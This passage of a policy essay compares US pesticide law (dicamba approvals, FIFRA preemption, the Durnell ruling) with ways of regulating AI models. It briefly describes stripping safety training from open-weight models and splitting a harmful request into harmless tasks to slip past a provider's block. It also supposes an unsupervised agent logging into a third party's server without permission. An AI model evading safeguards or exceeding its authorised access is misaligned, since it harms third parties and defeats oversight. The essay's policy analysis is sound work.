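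Farmers had therefore sprayed for three seasons, 2021 to 2023, under approvals that EPA had not issued lawfully. EPA softened the effect of the ruling in 2024 with another existing-stocks order, which let farmers use products that had already left the factory until deadlines that summer. The National Agricultural Law Center counts both 2024 and 2025 as seasons without an approved spray, but the order kept some spraying lawful in 2024. The two court defeats therefore stopped farmers from lawfully spraying dicamba over tolerant crops for only one full season, 2025, of the ten from 2017 to 2026.

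Bayer, BASF and Syngenta applied again, and in August 2025 EPA proposed registrations with no special time limit, which would have lasted at least 15 years. The approval it gave on 6 February 2026 covered only two seasons, and the labels expire on 6 February 2028, according to K-State Agronomy eUpdate's *EPA Approves Dicamba Over-the-Top Applications Through 2027*. EPA told Reuters that the approval was "deliberately temporary", according to Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?*. After the 2027 season, EPA plans to examine incident reports, environmental monitoring and compliance, then keep the rules, change them or end the approval.

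An expiry date helps EPA because the approval lapses if the agency does nothing, and the makers then have to justify a new one. To cancel a permanent registration, EPA might have had to spend years in a hearing. But a short approval can also expire before a court rules on it, as nearly happened with the first dicamba approval.

The 2026 rules set new limits on dose and temperature but remove the June and July cut-off dates, so spraying can continue into the hottest months. The National Family Farm Coalition also objects that EPA dropped a 100-foot buffer meant to protect endangered species.

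The coalition and three other groups went back to the Ninth Circuit on 20 February, the first day the approval counted as final for a lawsuit. They argue that EPA broke FIFRA and the Endangered Species Act, and they want the judges who ruled in 2020 to hear the case. As of early October 2026, there were no reports of a decision. Two of the groups have also sued for government records. The Center for Food Safety wants the Fish and Wildlife Service's files on endangered species, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Sues Fish and Wildlife for Pesticide Approval Documents* (2026). The Center for Biological Diversity wants records on the role of two EPA appointees who used to lobby for the chemical and soybean industries, according to its *Trump Administration Sued for Records Detailing Role of Former Industry Lobbyists* (2026).

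### Can users fix a product that drifts?

Dicamba's makers have tended to blame the way people use it. Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, attributed much of the damage in 2017 to applicators not following the label. When weeds survived spraying, the companies told EPA that most of the failures came from the weather or from mistakes such as spraying too late. Misuse probably caused some of the damage, since EPA found signs of illegal spraying. But if misuse were the only cause, training and restricted status should have reduced damage reports after 2017, unless increased spraying hid the improvement.

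Many cotton and soybean growers accept the rules because they want to keep using a weedkiller they need. Farm groups wrote to EPA in 2021 that dicamba controls weeds that other products no longer kill, and that it lets farmers avoid ploughing. Some asked for a later cut-off date for spraying soybeans. Kevin Johnson, an Illinois farmer who also works for the state's soybean association, told KCUR that his family plans its crops with the neighbours so that vulnerable fields are not next to sprayed ones. He blames "bad actors" for putting the product at risk.

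Growers of other crops disagree. Randall Vos, who advises Iowa fruit growers, pointed out that losing 5% of a crop can wipe out a typical profit. Environmental groups add that much of the damage is to plants not grown for sale. Prairie Rivers Network, which campaigns on the issue, reported in 2024 that 99.6% of the 280 Illinois sites it had surveyed had symptoms of herbicide drift. Herbicides other than dicamba can cause the same symptoms, but the group also found herbicide in 90% of its tree samples.

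The critics have a stronger case about vapour than about droplets. An applicator can see which way the wind is blowing and stop spraying, but can't recover dicamba that evaporates from the leaves two days later, and may never learn that it moved. Vapour can therefore be limited only by choices made before spraying, such as the dose, the additive and whether the weather is too hot. The 2026 label puts more weight on these choices than earlier labels did, which is a good reason to think it could work better. However, EPA also expected the 2020 label to work, and that label already required an additive against evaporation.

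Hockenberry and colleagues make a different criticism, that a careful applicator can end up breaking the law when the weather changes. If evaporation causes most of the damage, stricter rules put more applicators in violation but do little to protect their neighbours. State officials described the opposite problem to EPA. If an investigation found that the applicator had followed the label, the state took no action, even though the neighbour's crop was ruined.

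Some neighbours protect themselves by buying dicamba-tolerant seed that they don't plan to spray. About three-quarters of US cotton land and two-thirds of soybean land had tolerant varieties in 2021, but farmers had sprayed dicamba over only about half of that in 2020. EPA thought some had chosen the seed for its yield and others for protection. This makes the damage figures harder to interpret, because reports could fall as fewer vulnerable fields are left, even if just as much dicamba leaves the sprayed ones. Owners of orchards, oak woods and vegetable gardens cannot switch to a tolerant variety.

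The first results under the 2026 label will also be hard to interpret. Weed scientists told KCUR that they expected little extra spraying in the Midwest in 2026 because many farmers there had chosen their seed before EPA announced its decision. Few complaints in the first season would therefore not show that the restrictions work. To judge that, EPA would need to know how many acres farmers sprayed and to survey the neighbours directly, as the Department of Agriculture did in 2018.

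### Switching off an AI model

A company that hosts an AI model on its own computers can change it far faster than EPA can change a label. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days. Customers had no copies of the model, so there was no old stock to use up.

The same speed gives customers little protection. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users within days because so many complained. In late January 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the model again, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and it did so on 13 February. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid interface for the time being, much as farmers could still buy dicamba for corn while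 a court had stopped its use over soybeans.

OpenAI controlled the timing of its 2026 withdrawal, giving about two weeks' notice without needing anyone's permission. The withdrawal is not a close match for the dicamba rulings, because OpenAI did not present it as a response to harm. A pesticide maker that wanted to keep its product on sale could demand a hearing, and farmers could expect at least some allowance for stock they already had. Someone who has built a business or a daily routine around a hosted model has neither protection. But the delay that protects dicamba's users harms their neighbours, and a provider that finds a dangerous fault in its model should not have to wait 1,000 days to act.

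A developer that publishes a model's weights loses this control over every downloaded copy. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that the developer can no longer repair a safeguard or retire the model. It can still take the file off its own website and publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it.

Users also retrain a published model, merge it with others, compress it to run on cheaper machines or connect it to tools that let it act by itself, and then publish the result for others to alter. Toh and Jain argue that a regulator can therefore learn little about these altered versions from a safety test of the original. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers have weakened the safeguards of a hosted model through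 a service that lets customers adjust it, but there the provider can detect the change and withdraw the altered version.

Toh and Jain propose publishing the weights of less capable models, which students and researchers can study, run privately and adapt to neglected languages, and offering the most capable models only through controlled access. Their paper reports no experiments of its own, so it does not establish which models are too capable to publish. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that officials prepare to act if that changed. There is a case for caution whatever the threshold, because a developer cannot undo a release that turns out to be a mistake.

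An existing-stocks order covers a supply that shrinks, because farmers use up their dicamba and what they spray eventually breaks down. A ban on sales therefore removes a pesticide over time, even if officials never search farms for it. A model file does not run out, and one surviving copy can be duplicated to replace all the others. A government could make it illegal to run a withdrawn model, but to enforce the ban it would have to find the private computers still running it.

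Developers could get some of the benefit of a temporary approval by hosting a model for a trial period and publishing the weights only if nothing serious went wrong. But they would be relying on incident reports, and a trial with few reports would be weak evidence of safety if, as with dicamba, the people making the decision heard about only a small share of the damage. Users might also behave differently once they had the weights and nobody could monitor their use.

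## Who pays when approved use causes harm

A new label or a cancelled registration may prevent future damage, but it does not compensate someone who has already lost a crop or fallen ill. FIFRA gives injured people no right to sue, and its fines go to the government. They must usually seek compensation under state law, where the approved label affects whom they can sue and what they have to prove.

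### How a binding label affects a lawsuit

If an applicator violated the label, the injured person has strong evidence of carelessness, and in some states the violation is enough to prove it. Following the label helps the applicator's defence, but a court may still decide that a careful person would have done more, such as waiting for a cooler day.

A manufacturer sued over harm from its pesticide can argue that the user caused the harm by ignoring the label's instructions. It can also argue preemption, meaning that federal law prevented it from printing the warning the injured person says was missing. The preemption argument can succeed even if the user followed every instruction.

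### The uniformity clause and the peanut farmers

Section 24(a) of FIFRA lets a state regulate the sale or use of a pesticide, provided it does not allow anything federal law prohibits. Section 24(b) bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that US environmental laws often let states be stricter than the federal government, so the rule on labels is an exception.

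People were suing pesticide makers before 1947, and the 1972 Act did not clearly bar these suits. But in 1992 the Supreme Court decided in a cigarette case that a duty under state injury law could count as a state "requirement". Many courts then began using section 24(b) to dismiss suits against pesticide makers.

The U.S. Supreme Court reopened some of these claims in *Bates et al. v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005). Twenty-nine Texas peanut farmers had used Dow's new weedkiller Strongarm in the 2000 season, when its label recommended it for "all areas where peanuts are grown". The farmers alleged that it stunted peanuts in alkaline soil, which is typical of western Texas, and that Dow knew or should have known this. Before the next season, EPA approved a new label warning farmers in Texas and two neighbouring states not to use Strongarm on such soil.

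A lower court had rejected every claim that might give Dow a reason to change its label. The Supreme Court thought this went too far. A requirement is a rule that a company must obey, and a jury verdict that merely makes a new label attractive does not meet that definition. The Court replaced the lower court's approach with two questions:

- **Does the state-law duty concern labelling or packaging?** If not, section 24(b) does not apply. The farmers could therefore pursue claims for defective design, defective manufacture, negligent testing and breach of an express warranty.
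- **If it does, does it match the federal standard?** FIFRA already bans labels that are false or omit a necessary warning. A state may let people sue for the same failing, but it may not demand more.

The farmers' claims for fraud and failure to warn did concern the label. The Court sent them back to the lower court to decide whether Texas law matched FIFRA, because the parties had not fully argued that point.

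EPA had never checked Dow's claim that Strongarm suited all peanut land. In 1979 it had stopped routinely reviewing whether pesticides work, and in 1996 it told companies that approval did not mean a product would not damage crops. This lack of review became important two decades later, when the Court had to decide a case about a risk that EPA had reviewed many times.

### Monsanto v. Durnell

John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. In 2019 he sued Monsanto in Missouri, arguing that Roundup's label should have warned of cancer. A jury awarded him $1.25 million.

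EPA first approved a Roundup label without a cancer warning in 1974. It has repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient, glyphosate, is unlikely to cause cancer, and it kept that view after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree with EPA.

On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that EPA must decide that a label contains every necessary safety warning before approving it. The maker must then use that label and cannot add a cancer warning without EPA's agreement. A Missouri rule requiring one would therefore differ from the federal requirement, which section 24(b) prohibits.

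The majority distinguished *Bates* because that case concerned whether a product worked, which EPA does not normally review, while Durnell's concerned safety, which EPA does review. The majority also relied on a 2008 decision that federal approval of a medical device blocks state claims that would require a different device. The preemption clause for devices is almost identical to FIFRA's.

Durnell's best argument relied on another part of FIFRA, under which registration is no defence to an offence under the statute. He argued that if EPA can approve a label and later treat it as unlawful, a state court can also find it inadequate by the same standard. The majority replied that the provision applies only to federal enforcement. The government's lawyer had told the Court that EPA does not punish companies for using the label it approved.

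Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. She regarded EPA's approval as evidence, but not proof, that a label is adequate. In 2000 EPA had penalised Monsanto over a Roundup product with an approved label, because the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions. Jackson also cited at least six cases in which EPA had let companies add state-specific cancer warnings without prior approval, including a warning added by another subsidiary of Bayer, Monsanto's owner. The majority answered that even if Monsanto could have added a warning, EPA had not required it to.

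The majority is right that it would be unfair to make a company pay for using a label the government required. But the leaking product is a good reason to doubt that EPA's approval always settles whether a label is adequate. EPA had studied glyphosate and cancer far more closely than most risks, yet a federal appeals court threw out its 2020 glyphosate decision in 2022.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority but thought much of FIFRA might be unconstitutional. He argued that Congress may regulate trade between states, but not how someone uses Roundup in their own backyard. No other justice joined his opinion. If the Court adopted his view, many users would no longer have a federal duty to follow the label.

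### Which claims survive

Pesticide makers can still face some lawsuits after *Durnell*. The National Law Review notes that the Court addressed only labelling claims, so the design, manufacturing, testing and warranty claims allowed in *Bates* should remain available. Companies may also have a weaker defence against warning claims about risks that EPA has not examined closely. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the outcome to depend on how deep and specific EPA's review was. For example, a company with a conditional registration might struggle to rely on EPA's judgement if it had not yet submitted the required study of the risk in question.

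A design claim is usually harder to prove than a warning claim. In many states, the injured person has to show that the maker could reasonably have sold a safer version. If glyphosate itself allegedly caused the cancer, a safer version might have to be a different weedkiller. Durnell needed only to persuade the jury that Monsanto should have added a warning.

More than 100,000 people have sued Bayer over glyphosate and cancer, according to Kelleher's *In a MAHA win, House passes Farm Bill stripped of language*. High Plains Journal's *High court sides with Monsanto on Roundup cancer warning label* (2026) reports that most of the claims concern warnings and that Monsanto expects the high court's ruling to end them. Monsanto is still pursuing the class settlement it proposed in February 2026, which would pay current and future lymphoma claims through a long-term programme.

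The lawsuits affected Roundup even though its label never gained a cancer warning. Monsanto has phased out glyphosate in the products it sells for home use. Bayer announced the change in 2021, citing the risk of litigation and maintaining that the products were safe.

### What states may still do

A state can still ban a pesticide, as the majority noted in a footnote. It can also limit who buys a product and when, where or how they use it. Illinois may therefore prohibit dicamba spraying on hot days, even though EPA's label allows it. Local governments can often set their own rules, unless state law forbids it.

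A state that believes glyphosate causes cancer can therefore prohibit its sale but cannot require a cancer warning on the bottle, even though a ban would burden the maker and its customers much more. Section 24(b) makes more sense as a way to keep labels uniform than as a way to limit state interference.

The definition of a label is less clear. The National Law Review advises companies to check whether warnings that states require in shops or on websites might be "labeling" under federal law. If courts rule that they are, states would lose another way to inform buyers.

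### The 2026 Farm Bill

While *Durnell* was before the Court, pesticide makers also had a chance to win protection from Congress through the Farm Bill, a package of agricultural law renewed roughly every five years. The House Agriculture Committee voted 34 to 17, with seven Democrats in favour, to approve a version that required uniform pesticide labels nationwide and would have blocked many failure-to-warn claims. According to The New Lede's *House Farm Bill clears committee with controversial pesticide and livestock provisions intact* (2026), the committee rejected an amendment by Representative Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat, to remove the label provision. The bill also gave EPA more time to review hundreds of older pesticides.

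On 30 April the full House voted 280 to 142 for an amendment by Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, that removed the label provision. More than 70 Republicans and nearly all the Democrats supported it, after lobbying by the Make America Healthy Again movement. Kelleher reports that the amendment also removed a ban on state and local no-spray zones near schools. The House then passed the bill by 224 votes to 200.

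On 24 June, Picon and Yachnin (2026) reported in *Senate farm bill leaves out contentious policies. Democrats are not impressed* that the Senate's draft farm bill had also left out pesticide labelling. The next day, the Supreme Court gave pesticide makers much of what they had failed to get from the House.

After the ruling, the makers' opponents, rather than the makers, needed Congress to act. In August, Senate Republicans voted down a farm bill amendment to protect people's right to sue pesticide companies (Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), *Senate Republicans Vote Down Farm Bill Amendment On Pesticide Liability*, 2026). In November, more than 170 groups asked Democratic leaders to remove other provisions that they believed would weaken protection for endangered species and expose farmers to harmful pesticides (SEJ, *Groups Urge Dems To Remove Farm Bill Items That Weaken Pesticide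 Safety*, 2026).

### When a neighbour's tomatoes die

Suppose a soybean farmer sprays Bayer's dicamba product, Stryax, and follows every instruction on the label. Two days later, some of the dicamba evaporates and drifts onto the next farm, where a grower loses $60,000 worth of tomatoes. If spray droplets had killed the tomatoes instead, the farmer would have broken the label.

The table gives the tomato grower's main options. State laws differ, and no court has yet applied *Durnell* to these exact facts.

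| Whom the grower sues | Claim | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Soybean farmer | Negligence | Difficult, because following the label is evidence of care. The grower must show that a careful farmer would have done more. |
| Soybean farmer | Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness | Possible only in states that apply it to this kind of spraying. |
| Bayer | Failure to warn | Probably barred, because EPA studied evaporation and chose the label's restrictions on it. |
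| Bayer | Defective design or negligent testing | Section 24(b) should not bar it. The grower must prove that the design or testing was faulty and caused the loss. |
| EPA | Careless approval | Almost certain to fail, because federal law protects agencies from damages suits over this kind of policy judgement. |

Some growers have won strict liability claims. In *Langan v. Valicopters* (1977), Washington's supreme court upheld an award to organic farmers after a crop-dusting company's insecticide drifted onto their land. The court considered aerial spraying abnormally dangerous, so the farmers did not have to prove that the company was careless. A court might not apply strict liability to spraying from a tractor.

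Growers have also recovered damages from manufacturers. In 2020 a federal jury in Missouri ordered Monsanto and BASF to pay a peach farm $15 million for dicamba damage, on claims that included negligent design and failure to warn. The jury added $250 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $60 million. In 2022 an appeals court upheld the companies' liability, although they had blamed other farmers' illegal spraying, and ordered a new trial on the punitive award. After *Durnell*, a similar grower would be safer relying on a design claim than on a failure-to-warn claim.

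A peach farm with millions of dollars at stake can afford chemists and weather experts. A grower who loses a $60,000 tomato crop could spend more on those experts than a court would award. The soybean farmer's insurer might pay, but only if the policy covers drift. So the tomato grower could bear the whole loss even though the soybean farmer, Bayer and EPA had all followed the law.

If the soybean farmer had sprayed in a 15 mph wind, the grower would have a much easier claim against the farmer, and Bayer could blame the misuse. If the spray had damaged the farmer's own soybeans, the farmer could sue Bayer over the product's design or a broken promise about the product. Bayer would then point to the limits on its liability printed at the end of the label.

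### Does the label shift blame to applicators?

Hockenberry and colleagues argue that a binding label helps manufacturers blame farmers for injuries. A long label makes this easier, because a lawyer is more likely to find a mistake when there are more instructions to follow. One missing wind reading in a farmer's spraying records, for example, could damage the farmer's credibility even if the wind was within the limits.

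*Durnell* adds to the concern because a maker now has a defence against warning claims even when the user did nothing wrong. Pingree argued that the House's label provision would "slam the courthouse doors on people who've been poisoned and harmed". Jackson argued that makers who can be sued over missing warnings have a reason to keep looking for new dangers and to ask EPA for better labels. Without the threat of lawsuits, more depends on makers' legal duty to report harm, and EPA has already had to remind the dicamba makers of that duty.

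Defenders of the ruling reply that one expert agency should set one warning for the whole country. EPA can examine all the studies, while a jury hears from one ill person and the experts each side has hired. Juries in different states could reach opposite conclusions about the same product. CropLife America (2026) told the Court that uniform labels support EPA's science-based approvals. Kavanaugh added that a single label can help a national market run efficiently. Too many warnings can also make the important ones harder to find, which is already a problem with a 44-page label.

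The case for relying on EPA depends on the quality of its reviews. Durnell's lawyer, Ashley Keller, argued that the Food and Drug Administration receives more rigorous data before approving a drug and changes labels more often than EPA does, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026). EPA's two court defeats over dicamba and its long failure to track the studies that conditional registrations required support his doubts.

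A law can require a uniform label and still compensate injured people. In 1986 Congress limited lawsuits against makers of childhood vaccines but created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people with certain injuries. A similar fund could pay the tomato grower without letting juries effectively change the label's warnings. FIFRA has no such fund, so a few injured people bear much of the cost of a uniform warning that benefits everyone who buys or sells the pesticide.

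### Certification as a defence for AI companies

Several proposals would give AI developers legal protection if they meet safety or disclosure rules. The best known began as California's SB 813. The law firm Pillsbury describes the first version, from 2025, as a "certification shield". Under that version, California's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A developer sued over harm from a certified system could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the injured person's account is true.

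The protection in SB 813 would have resembled what pesticide makers gained in *Durnell*, but with a weaker regulator behind it. EPA can demand new studies from a registrant and change or cancel an approval. Under SB 813, a private body would have done the certifying, and it might have lost customers if its standards were strict.

The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such shield. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit done to one of the law's recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can still find a developer liable after seeing evidence that it passed an audit. This is closer to Jackson's view of EPA's approval than to the majority's.

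The law also makes audits voluntary. A state agency must write the criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. Developers may pay these auditors at market rates, but payment cannot depend on the result. The agency may suspend an auditor for conflicts of interest or false statements. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, says the law takes effect on 1 January, but developers may have to wait until 2028 to hire an approved auditor.

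The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their models to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing how the model works and where it fails, and it would lose protection for reckless or deliberate misconduct. The professional would remain responsible for the advice. As with a restricted pesticide, the maker would supply the instructions and a trained user would take on much of the risk. But no agency would approve the documents in advance, so the developer's protection would depend on warnings it had written itself.

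### Federal preemption of state AI laws

AI companies also want uniform national rules, for some of the same reasons as pesticide makers. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked officials to draft, for Congress, a federal framework that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

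An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Congress had not passed a general law overriding state AI rules when California enacted SB 813, and McNerney defended the new law by arguing that the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

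Section 24(b) overrides state labeling rules because EPA reviews and approves a federal label. The House's proposed ban on state AI laws had no such review behind it, since no federal agency approves a developer's safety tests or instructions for users. Congress could copy the pesticide arrangement more closely by creating a federal review and preempting only state rules on the matters it covered. States could then still ban particular uses of AI, as they can ban a pesticide, and people could still sue over a defective design. Whether they could also sue over a missing warning would depend on how Congress worded the preemption clause. The courts took more than 50 years to settle that question for pesticides.

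## Would the same division of duties work for general-purpose AI?

Congress could copy more of the pesticide system than preemption, but the parts of FIFRA depend on each other. The maker's studies shape the label, the label binds the user, and inspectors check whether the user followed it. Taking a hypothetical AI model through the whole system shows which parts would work for AI.

Nobody has proposed the law described here. Its steps come from FIFRA, and the judgements about how well they fit AI are inferences from the pesticide record unless credited to a named writer.

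### Taking one model through a FIFRA-style law

Suppose a company called Harrow builds a general-purpose model that drafts letters, translates and writes software. In Harrow's tests, the model also finds previously unknown flaws in widely used programs and writes attacks that exploit them. Harrow wants to sell access through a website and a paid interface, and will not publish the weights. One likely customer is Ruiz, a security tester hired by a hospital to test its network for weaknesses.

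| Step | Who holds the duty for a pesticide | Who would hold it for Harrow's model |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The registrant files the formula, studies and a proposed label. | Harrow files a description of the model and its safeguards, test results and proposed conditions of use. |
| Approval | EPA weighs risks against benefits. | A federal regulator does the same. |
| Conditions of use | EPA approves the label, and every user must follow it. | The regulator approves the conditions, and every customer must follow them. |
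| Restriction | EPA reserves some products or uses for certified applicators. | The regulator names the restricted functions, and Harrow blocks them for customers without a certificate. |
| Certification | The state certifies the applicator, and the dealer checks the certificate. | A public body certifies Ruiz, and Harrow checks her certificate. |
| Supervision | The certified applicator instructs and controls uncertified workers. | Ruiz instructs and controls the AI agent she sets to work. |
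| Inspection | State inspectors visit farms and shops. | Harrow monitors requests, and a public inspector checks Harrow's records. |

The application would cause trouble at once, because a pesticide registration covers a fixed formula. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a model's abilities also depend on the software around it and on how much computing power it uses while working on a question. The same model usually does better when it has longer to think, so Harrow's test results would mean little unless it also reported the time limits and tools it had allowed. The registration would have to cover the model together with its tools, safeguards and limits. If Harrow later let the model work ten times longer on each problem, it would need to amend the registration, much as a pesticide company needs approval to raise the dose on its label.

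Harrow also could not file data on every use, as a pesticide company does for each crop. The nearest substitute is a list of dangerous functions, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon, with a required test for each. The regulator would have to write the list, because a company writing its own could leave out the function that worried it most. Harms missing from the list would not be examined until they happened.

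Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that laws that apply only to models with dangerous properties give developers a reason not to look for those properties. FIFRA avoids this problem because a company generally cannot sell a pesticide without data. An AI law could avoid it by requiring every developer above a certain size to run the tests, whatever the tests were likely to find.

The regulator would then weigh risks against benefits. The benefit is clear, because Ruiz could find the hospital's weaknesses before a criminal did. The risk is harder to estimate. EPA can measure how much spray reaches a stream, but nobody knows in advance how many customers will try to misuse a model or how long its safeguards will hold. A temporary approval for a small group of vetted customers would supply some of that evidence. Like EPA's 2026 dicamba approval, it would expire, and Harrow would have to apply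 again to renew it.

Delay would be a problem here, as it is at EPA. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider approval rules sound policy but warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. The law would have to settle what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. During a backlog, letting models go on sale automatically would let dangerous ones through, while keeping them off the market would hold up harmless ones. A compromise would let Harrow sell the ordinary functions once the deadline passed and keep the restricted ones closed until the regulator decided.

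The regulator would also need clear powers. The AI Now Institute, which studied drug regulation as a model for AI, notes that the Supreme Court in 2024 told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. In 2022 the Court required agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress before acting on questions of great economic and political significance. Whether to refuse an AI model would probably count as such a question, so Congress would have to write that power into the statute, as it did for EPA in 1972.

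If the regulator approved the model, the conditions of use would have to be modelled on today's usage policies instead of a pesticide label, permitting any lawful use except a few named functions, such as writing working attacks and running them against live systems. Customers who wanted those functions would need a certificate, written permission from the system's owner, a list of the machines they may access and a qualified person on call.

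Unlike a usage policy, though, these conditions would bind Ruiz by law. Breaking into a computer without permission is already a federal crime, so the new offence would mostly add duties that apply before any break-in. Ruiz would break the law by running the agent without recorded permission, even if it never got into a computer, just as a farmer who keeps no wind record violates the dicamba label even if none of the herbicide drifts.

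Restricting functions would be the least reliable part of the system. EPA can split one chemical into two registered products because it knows who buys each. Harrow would have to recognise a restricted function from the request itself, and many requests do not reveal it. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which argues for treating AI as a normal technology, gives the example of a fraudster targeting a company's employee by email. The fraudster collects public information, picks a target and asks a model for a persuasive message. Each task is harmless alone, and only the fraudster's own program combines them. Harrow's block would catch a plain request for an attack but miss one that a customer had divided into harmless tasks.

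An exam cannot test honesty, so the certifying body would have to rely on Ruiz's record, and Harrow would have to check the hospital's permission for each job, a check that pesticide dealers do not make.

A public inspector would need access to Harrow's records, because Harrow would be policing its own paying customers. The records would be sensitive, because a log of Ruiz's tests would also show the hospital's weak points. The inspector could examine samples under strict confidentiality, and the law could set a date for deleting the rest. Customers abroad would still be out of the inspector's reach, so Harrow would have to refuse them the restricted functions unless their own governments ran comparable schemes.

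### No listed uses and no fixed dose

Pesticide studies are informative because EPA knows what the product is for. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe the same advantage in older AI systems built for a single task. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay can test its model on past borrowers whose outcomes it knows. The test has a clear target, it covers the cases the model will be used on, and another tester can repeat it.

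A general-purpose model has no such target. Testers use benchmarks of broad abilities, such as reasoning, whose connection to real tasks Wang and colleagues call "often quite tenuous". Customers also change a model's behaviour with instructions and further training, so the developer's test results may not hold in use. This weakens the precedent for approval, because EPA's finding that a product is safe when used as directed relies on studies of that use.

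Chemical risk is also hard to measure, so the difference between chemicals and AI is smaller than it appears. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on the history of environmental health regulation, describes how federal agencies in the 1970s drew very different risk estimates from the same studies because they used different methods to extrapolate from animals on high doses to people on low ones. Scientists still dispute how to do this. But the essay concedes that the set of chemicals is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying and a minor change can alter how safe a model is.

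A regulator could not certify that a general model is safe, but it could restrict a function that testers had seen the model perform. If Harrow's model writes a working attack in a test, the regulator could limit that use without first predicting all the others.

### Copies and altered versions

FIFRA's controls depend on the product in use being the one EPA approved. A company that changes the formula has to get the change approved before it sells the result. Under the same rule, anyone who altered an open-weight model and published the result would have to register it. An agency could not review all of these models one by one. Toh and Jain note that public repositories already host millions of models, many of them altered versions of a comparatively small number of originals.

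Liability also gets harder to assign. Wang and colleagues write that, under product law, the maker of a part is usually responsible only if the part itself was defective or the maker helped build it into the larger product. Courts can apply that rule to a faulty brake in a car because they can still examine the brake. But once someone has retrained a model for a new purpose, nobody can separate the original model from the changes.

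The pesticide precedent is weakest for models whose developers publish the weights. A developer cannot recall published weights, so FIFRA has little to offer after release, and the useful point of control is the decision to publish. By contrast, a hosted model stays on the provider's computers, and each customer uses the version the regulator approved.

A test in Toh and Jain's paper would help with that decision by checking whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. Harrow's model would have to pass it with the attack functions included, and current safeguards would probably fail. The paper also proposes that a declared purpose should never lower a model's tier, so a developer could not escape control by marketing a strong model for classrooms. FIFRA is more exposed to that tactic because whether a substance counts as a pesticide depends largely on what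 the seller intends it for.

### A provider that can watch

A hosted AI provider can check a certificate at every request, refuse a job and limit the number of attempts. These powers address the main weakness of the pesticide precedent, which is that states can inspect only a small fraction of users.

General-purpose AI may need a different division of duties. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) includes among its principles for designing AI rules that responsibility should go to the party that can avoid the harm at the least cost. For a pesticide in the field, that is usually the applicator. For a hosted model it is often the provider, which can block a request it recognises as dangerous more cheaply than an inspector can catch the sender. Ruiz is still better placed to hold some duties, because she knows whether the hospital has agreed to the test and which machines belong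 to it.

A model could judge a customer's intentions better if it knew more about that person, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay warns that giving it personal records and wide access would create new ways for private data to leak. A law that held Harrow responsible for every misuse would push it towards collecting that information. Harrow's duty would work better if it covered only what Harrow could see from the requests, the account and the certificate.

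### Agents that work alone

Suppose Ruiz starts an AI agent on the hospital's network and goes home. Overnight, the agent finds a stored password for a server at the hospital's laundry supplier and logs in, without the supplier's permission, to look for more weaknesses. This resembles spray drift, because a lawful job has crossed a boundary while the qualified person was elsewhere.

FIFRA's rule on absent supervision relies on the worker to notice trouble and call. It also relies on the worker having a personal stake, since the worker breathes the spray and can face a penalty. The agent has no such stake, and it may not recognise the boundary at all. It also works faster than a person can follow, and Ruiz could run dozens of agents at once. Federal law does not limit the number of workers per applicator, which would be a serious gap if the workers were software.

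Toh and Jain offer a scale of autonomy that could replace the single rule on supervision. At level 0 a system only answers prompts. At level 1 it uses tools, with a person confirming each use, and at level 2 it carries out plans with human checkpoints. At level 3 it acts for long periods with delegated authority, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, create further agents or change how it runs. They would move systems at the top two levels towards their most restricted tier even if the systems' other abilities were modest.

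A regulator could attach conditions to each level. Ruiz might let a level 2 agent work overnight if it had to stop and wait for her before entering any new machine. For a level 3 agent, the regulator could require a technical barrier that keeps it inside the hospital's network, because the agent may not follow an instruction to stay there. Pesticide law already varies supervision in this way. The supervising applicator may be absent when some products are used, but uncertified workers may not use paraquat at all.

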